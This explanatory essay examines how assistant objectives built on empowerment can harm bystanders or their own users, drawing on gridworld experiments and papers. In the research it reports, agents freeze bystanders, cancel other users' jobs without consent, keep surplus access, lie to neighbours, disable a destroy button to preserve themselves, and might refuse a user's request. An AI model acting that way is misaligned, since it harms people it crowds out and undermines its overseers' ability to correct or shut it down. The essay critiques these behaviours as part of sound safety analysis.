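Suppose only three vans are left to rent in town for the Saturday of Maya's move, and all three can be cancelled for a full refund until Friday. Her assistant doesn't know yet how much furniture she will take, so it books all three and plans to cancel two of them. This costs Maya nothing and lets her decide later. But Omar, who needs a van the same day, finds none, and by Friday he may have paid for something more expensive or given up.

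Suppose a spare booking is worth 10 pounds to Maya but has a 50% chance of turning away someone who would lose 60 pounds. It then costs strangers 30 pounds on average. Holding spare bookings is also self-defeating if the practice spreads. If every customer's assistant holds three vans, a town with 30 vans can serve only ten customers until the cancellations come in.

*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Resy, an online booking platform, banned bots after agents swarmed its restaurants. The report doesn't show agents holding spare tables, but a diner who loses a table to an agent is in much the same position as Omar. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that direct competition between people's agents could create new differences in power, depending on who has agents and how good those agents are.

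### Measuring what a bystander loses

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first posted in November 2025, defines Omar's kind of loss. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting less, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The *bystander disempowerment* that a trained assistant causes is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

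where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as acting at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. The measure can register losses that relative reachability would miss. Omar might still get a van if Maya's assistant cancels in time, but whether he gets one no longer depends on anything he does.

The paper's theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does, and let $\epsilon$ be the most the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. The bystander loses overall if

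$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$$

If the assistant takes four extra actions of this kind and Omar loses at least half a bit from each, he loses at least 2 bits in total, so he is worse off unless he gains as much elsewhere. This simple arithmetic shows that scarcity alone isn't enough, because the harm depends on how often the assistant takes such actions.

The researchers tested this on 5-by-5 boards with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal square, scored a point and received a new goal, with boxes and walls in their way. The assistant was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal, and the bystander was never part of its reward. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts and shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

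| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the board | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%. Most of these rates are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, but 96% is strong evidence. The comparison in the last row is also more lenient, because the random assistant used as the reference can freeze people and will sometimes do so.

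A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. With the empowerment objective, the rate fell when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated her movements as noise and froze her to remove it. The empowerment assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moved at random, so it had less to gain from stopping her.

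In one of the worst layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started boxed into a corner and the assistant never let her out, because the user had no use for that corner. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Most people would judge it less harshly than freezing her, but the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

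The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tested this on 110 further layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's. The joint objective weighted the two people equally, but the researchers see no objective way to choose the weights. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic for an assistant booking vans in a city.

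### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

Language-model agents can also harm one another's users. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave 4 to 16 simulated researchers an agent each and a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Claude Opus 5 never did, but Sonnet 5 also judged what counted as consent.

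Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A developer who looked only at the total would see an improvement, even though someone's job had disappeared. A single agent serving everybody did better still. With Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible value, while the team of separate agents achieved 30%. Maya and Omar have no shared agent, but a van firm could partly fill that role by limiting each customer to one booking.

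Leaving bystanders entirely alone can also be a mistake. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, an agent could get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving another patient's routine appointment. In more than half of the cases where Opus 5's agents missed the urgent patient's deadline, they had booked a later day instead. With clearer instructions to book the urgent patient, they both met the deadline and found the displaced patient a new time in 95% of cases, up from 71%.

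### Adding up several people's power

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to consider everyone's power, with extra weight on whoever has least. If $I_h$ is person $h$'s individual power in bits, the total is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. In their 2025 paper they chose $\xi = 1$. Each person then adds one divided by the number of goals she can reliably attain, and the system tries to make the sum small.

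Suppose Maya can attain 16 goals and Omar 4, so the sum is $1/16 + 1/4 = 0.3125$. Taking one goal from Omar raises his term from 0.25 to 0.333. Maya's whole term is 0.0625, so no number of extra options for her could make up for his loss. An assistant with this objective wouldn't take a van from Omar to give her a spare.

The assistant would also give up seven of Maya's options to gain Omar one. Cutting her from 16 goals to 9 and raising him from 4 to 5 gives $1/9 + 1/5 = 0.311$, which is slightly better than before. Nothing in the formula identifies Maya as the user. She could reasonably refuse to pay for an assistant like this, or to give it access to her savings.

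The protection for the weakest is also less firm than it sounds. Heitzig and Potham prove that with $\xi = 1$, taking away a person's last choice between two things can't be offset by giving any amount of power to one other person who started with two, but it can be offset by giving enough power to two such people. If Omar falls from two goals to one while Maya and her sister each rise from two to five, the sum drops from 1.5 to 1.4, which counts as progress under the measure. A larger $\xi$ raises the number of gainers required, but no fixed value protects Omar if enough other people gain.

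*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* concedes that this aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defends it by appealing to minimal individual rights. It also suggests a version better suited to a personal assistant, which would serve its own user but could take only actions that don't lower everyone's total long-term power. Maya's assistant would then have no duty to give her options away. Applied strictly, though, this limit could rule out ordinary actions such as renting a flat, which takes it from every other applicant.

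### The pause button and the destroy button

The same objective gives the assistant a reason to protect itself when its user's options depend on it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, one person has a pause button, which she can release, and a destroy button, which is final. The robot can disable either button. Suppose she can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, each working button adds one more goal, and the robot discounts the future by 1% per step.

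When she pauses the robot, she temporarily loses about ten goals. By the paper's formulas, the robot leaves the pause button working as long as it expects her to use it less than about one time in 11. If she destroys the robot, she loses those goals permanently. If she pauses the robot 1% of the time, it disables the destroy button unless her chance of pressing that button at each step is below about one in 1,200.

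So the robot leaves the destroy button working only when it thinks she will hardly ever want it. This is partly because the robot is useful to her. But by the same formulas, even a robot that added nothing to her other goals would switch the button off if her chance of pressing it were above about 1% per step, because destroying the robot also ends the choices the buttons gave her.

The pause result is more fragile than the paper suggests. The 2026 version labels these amounts as bits, but its formulas use them as numbers of goals. If the robot's help were worth ten bits, the threshold for leaving the pause button on would fall from one in 11 to about one in 1,000.

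The model also assumes that the person presses each button with a fixed probability, whatever the robot has done. The robot therefore cannot learn from her wish to destroy it whether it is faulty. If Maya wants to get rid of her assistant because it has misread her finances, this counts in the model as an unlucky loss of help. The model doesn't include a replacement either, although she could probably have another assistant by the evening.

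Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this behaviour is bad, because the robot resists only when resisting increases human power by their measure. That defence is weak, because people most need a destroy button when the measure is wrong. Heitzig and Potham themselves expect their measure to miss important aspects of power, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a design closer to what Maya needs. The system's overriding aim is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. It has a reason to preserve itself only so far as that maintains their control, so disabling their destroy button would seem to defeat its purpose.

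### More power for the assistant, and false beliefs

An assistant can also gain more power than the person it is helping. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in any box have labels that its user can read. The robot gives her those and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box. If the next box opens only after someone flips the leftover switches, the robot flips them without knowing what she would want.

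Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem while the person's power is also growing. It seems to be a real problem for Maya, whose assistant could collect access to her bank, email and landlord's website because each helps with the move, and then keep all of it. AUP's penalty on gains in the agent's own abilities would discourage this.

The objective can even favour lying. Suppose Maya and a neighbour both need the lift on Saturday morning. If both insist on going first, each has a one in six chance of finishing on time. If only one insists, that person is certain to finish on time and the other has a one in three chance. If both give way and share, each has a three in four chance.

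Each person does best to give way if they expect the other to insist, so an assistant could get both to give way by telling each that the other will insist. If their beliefs were accurate, one would insist and the other would probably be late, which the measure ranks lower than both giving way. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. That penalty would apply to this lie, but not to a false claim that no other flats are available.

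The robot also withholds options that could close many others. In one calculation, it decides whether to give a person who can attain 100 goals a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds a little to her choices, but the robot provides it only if her chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to that, but the same reasoning could lead an assistant to refuse when Maya asks it to lock away her savings.

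Dependence on the assistant makes several of these problems worse. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests having the robot plan for the chance that it stops working, and also assume a small chance that it will become corrupt and start reducing people's power. The second precaution would give it a reason not to collect access that a hostile successor could use. Planning for its own absence should also make it less protective of itself, because the amount of pausing it tolerates is roughly inversely proportional to the number of goals that only it makes possible. Heitzig and Potham did not test these remedies.

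### What changes if the assistant only avoids destroying options

If a rule only requires an assistant not to destroy Maya's options, the assistant has no reason to book spare vans, collect passwords or mislead the neighbours, because it can comply without doing so. The rule also counts against disabling a destroy button, since that takes an option from her, but only if the rule applies to each action separately. A rule that limits losses in total long-term power could still let the assistant disable the button and count its future help as compensation.

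Preferring reversible choices carries an intermediate risk of harm. Choosing a refundable van over a non-refundable one does Omar no extra harm, but an assistant that can cancel for free may soon start holding three vans at once.

An assistant that acts with restraint can still harm bystanders. Maya's laptop might hold private messages from a former partner who has asked her to delete them. An assistant that keeps a copy in case she wants them back protects her options but harms the former partner. If it waits until the last permitted day to send her notice, her landlord has less time to find a new tenant. The goal-inferring assistant that froze bystanders wasn't trying to preserve anybody's options, so a rule that protects only Maya's options wouldn't have stopped it.

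Dependence can also build up without the assistant destroying any option. If the assistant deals with Maya's landlords and bills for five years, she may no longer know whom to call or what she has agreed to. Someone checking each action separately would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the assistant would have to keep records she can use without it, and sometimes leave her to do things herself.

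To protect bystanders, the assistant needs a rule that still lets Maya compete for a flat. It could book what she will probably use, release anything else as soon as her plans are clear, and interfere with other people's bookings only if they consent. Under that rule it would book one van, and if she might need a larger one, it would ask her how much furniture she is taking.
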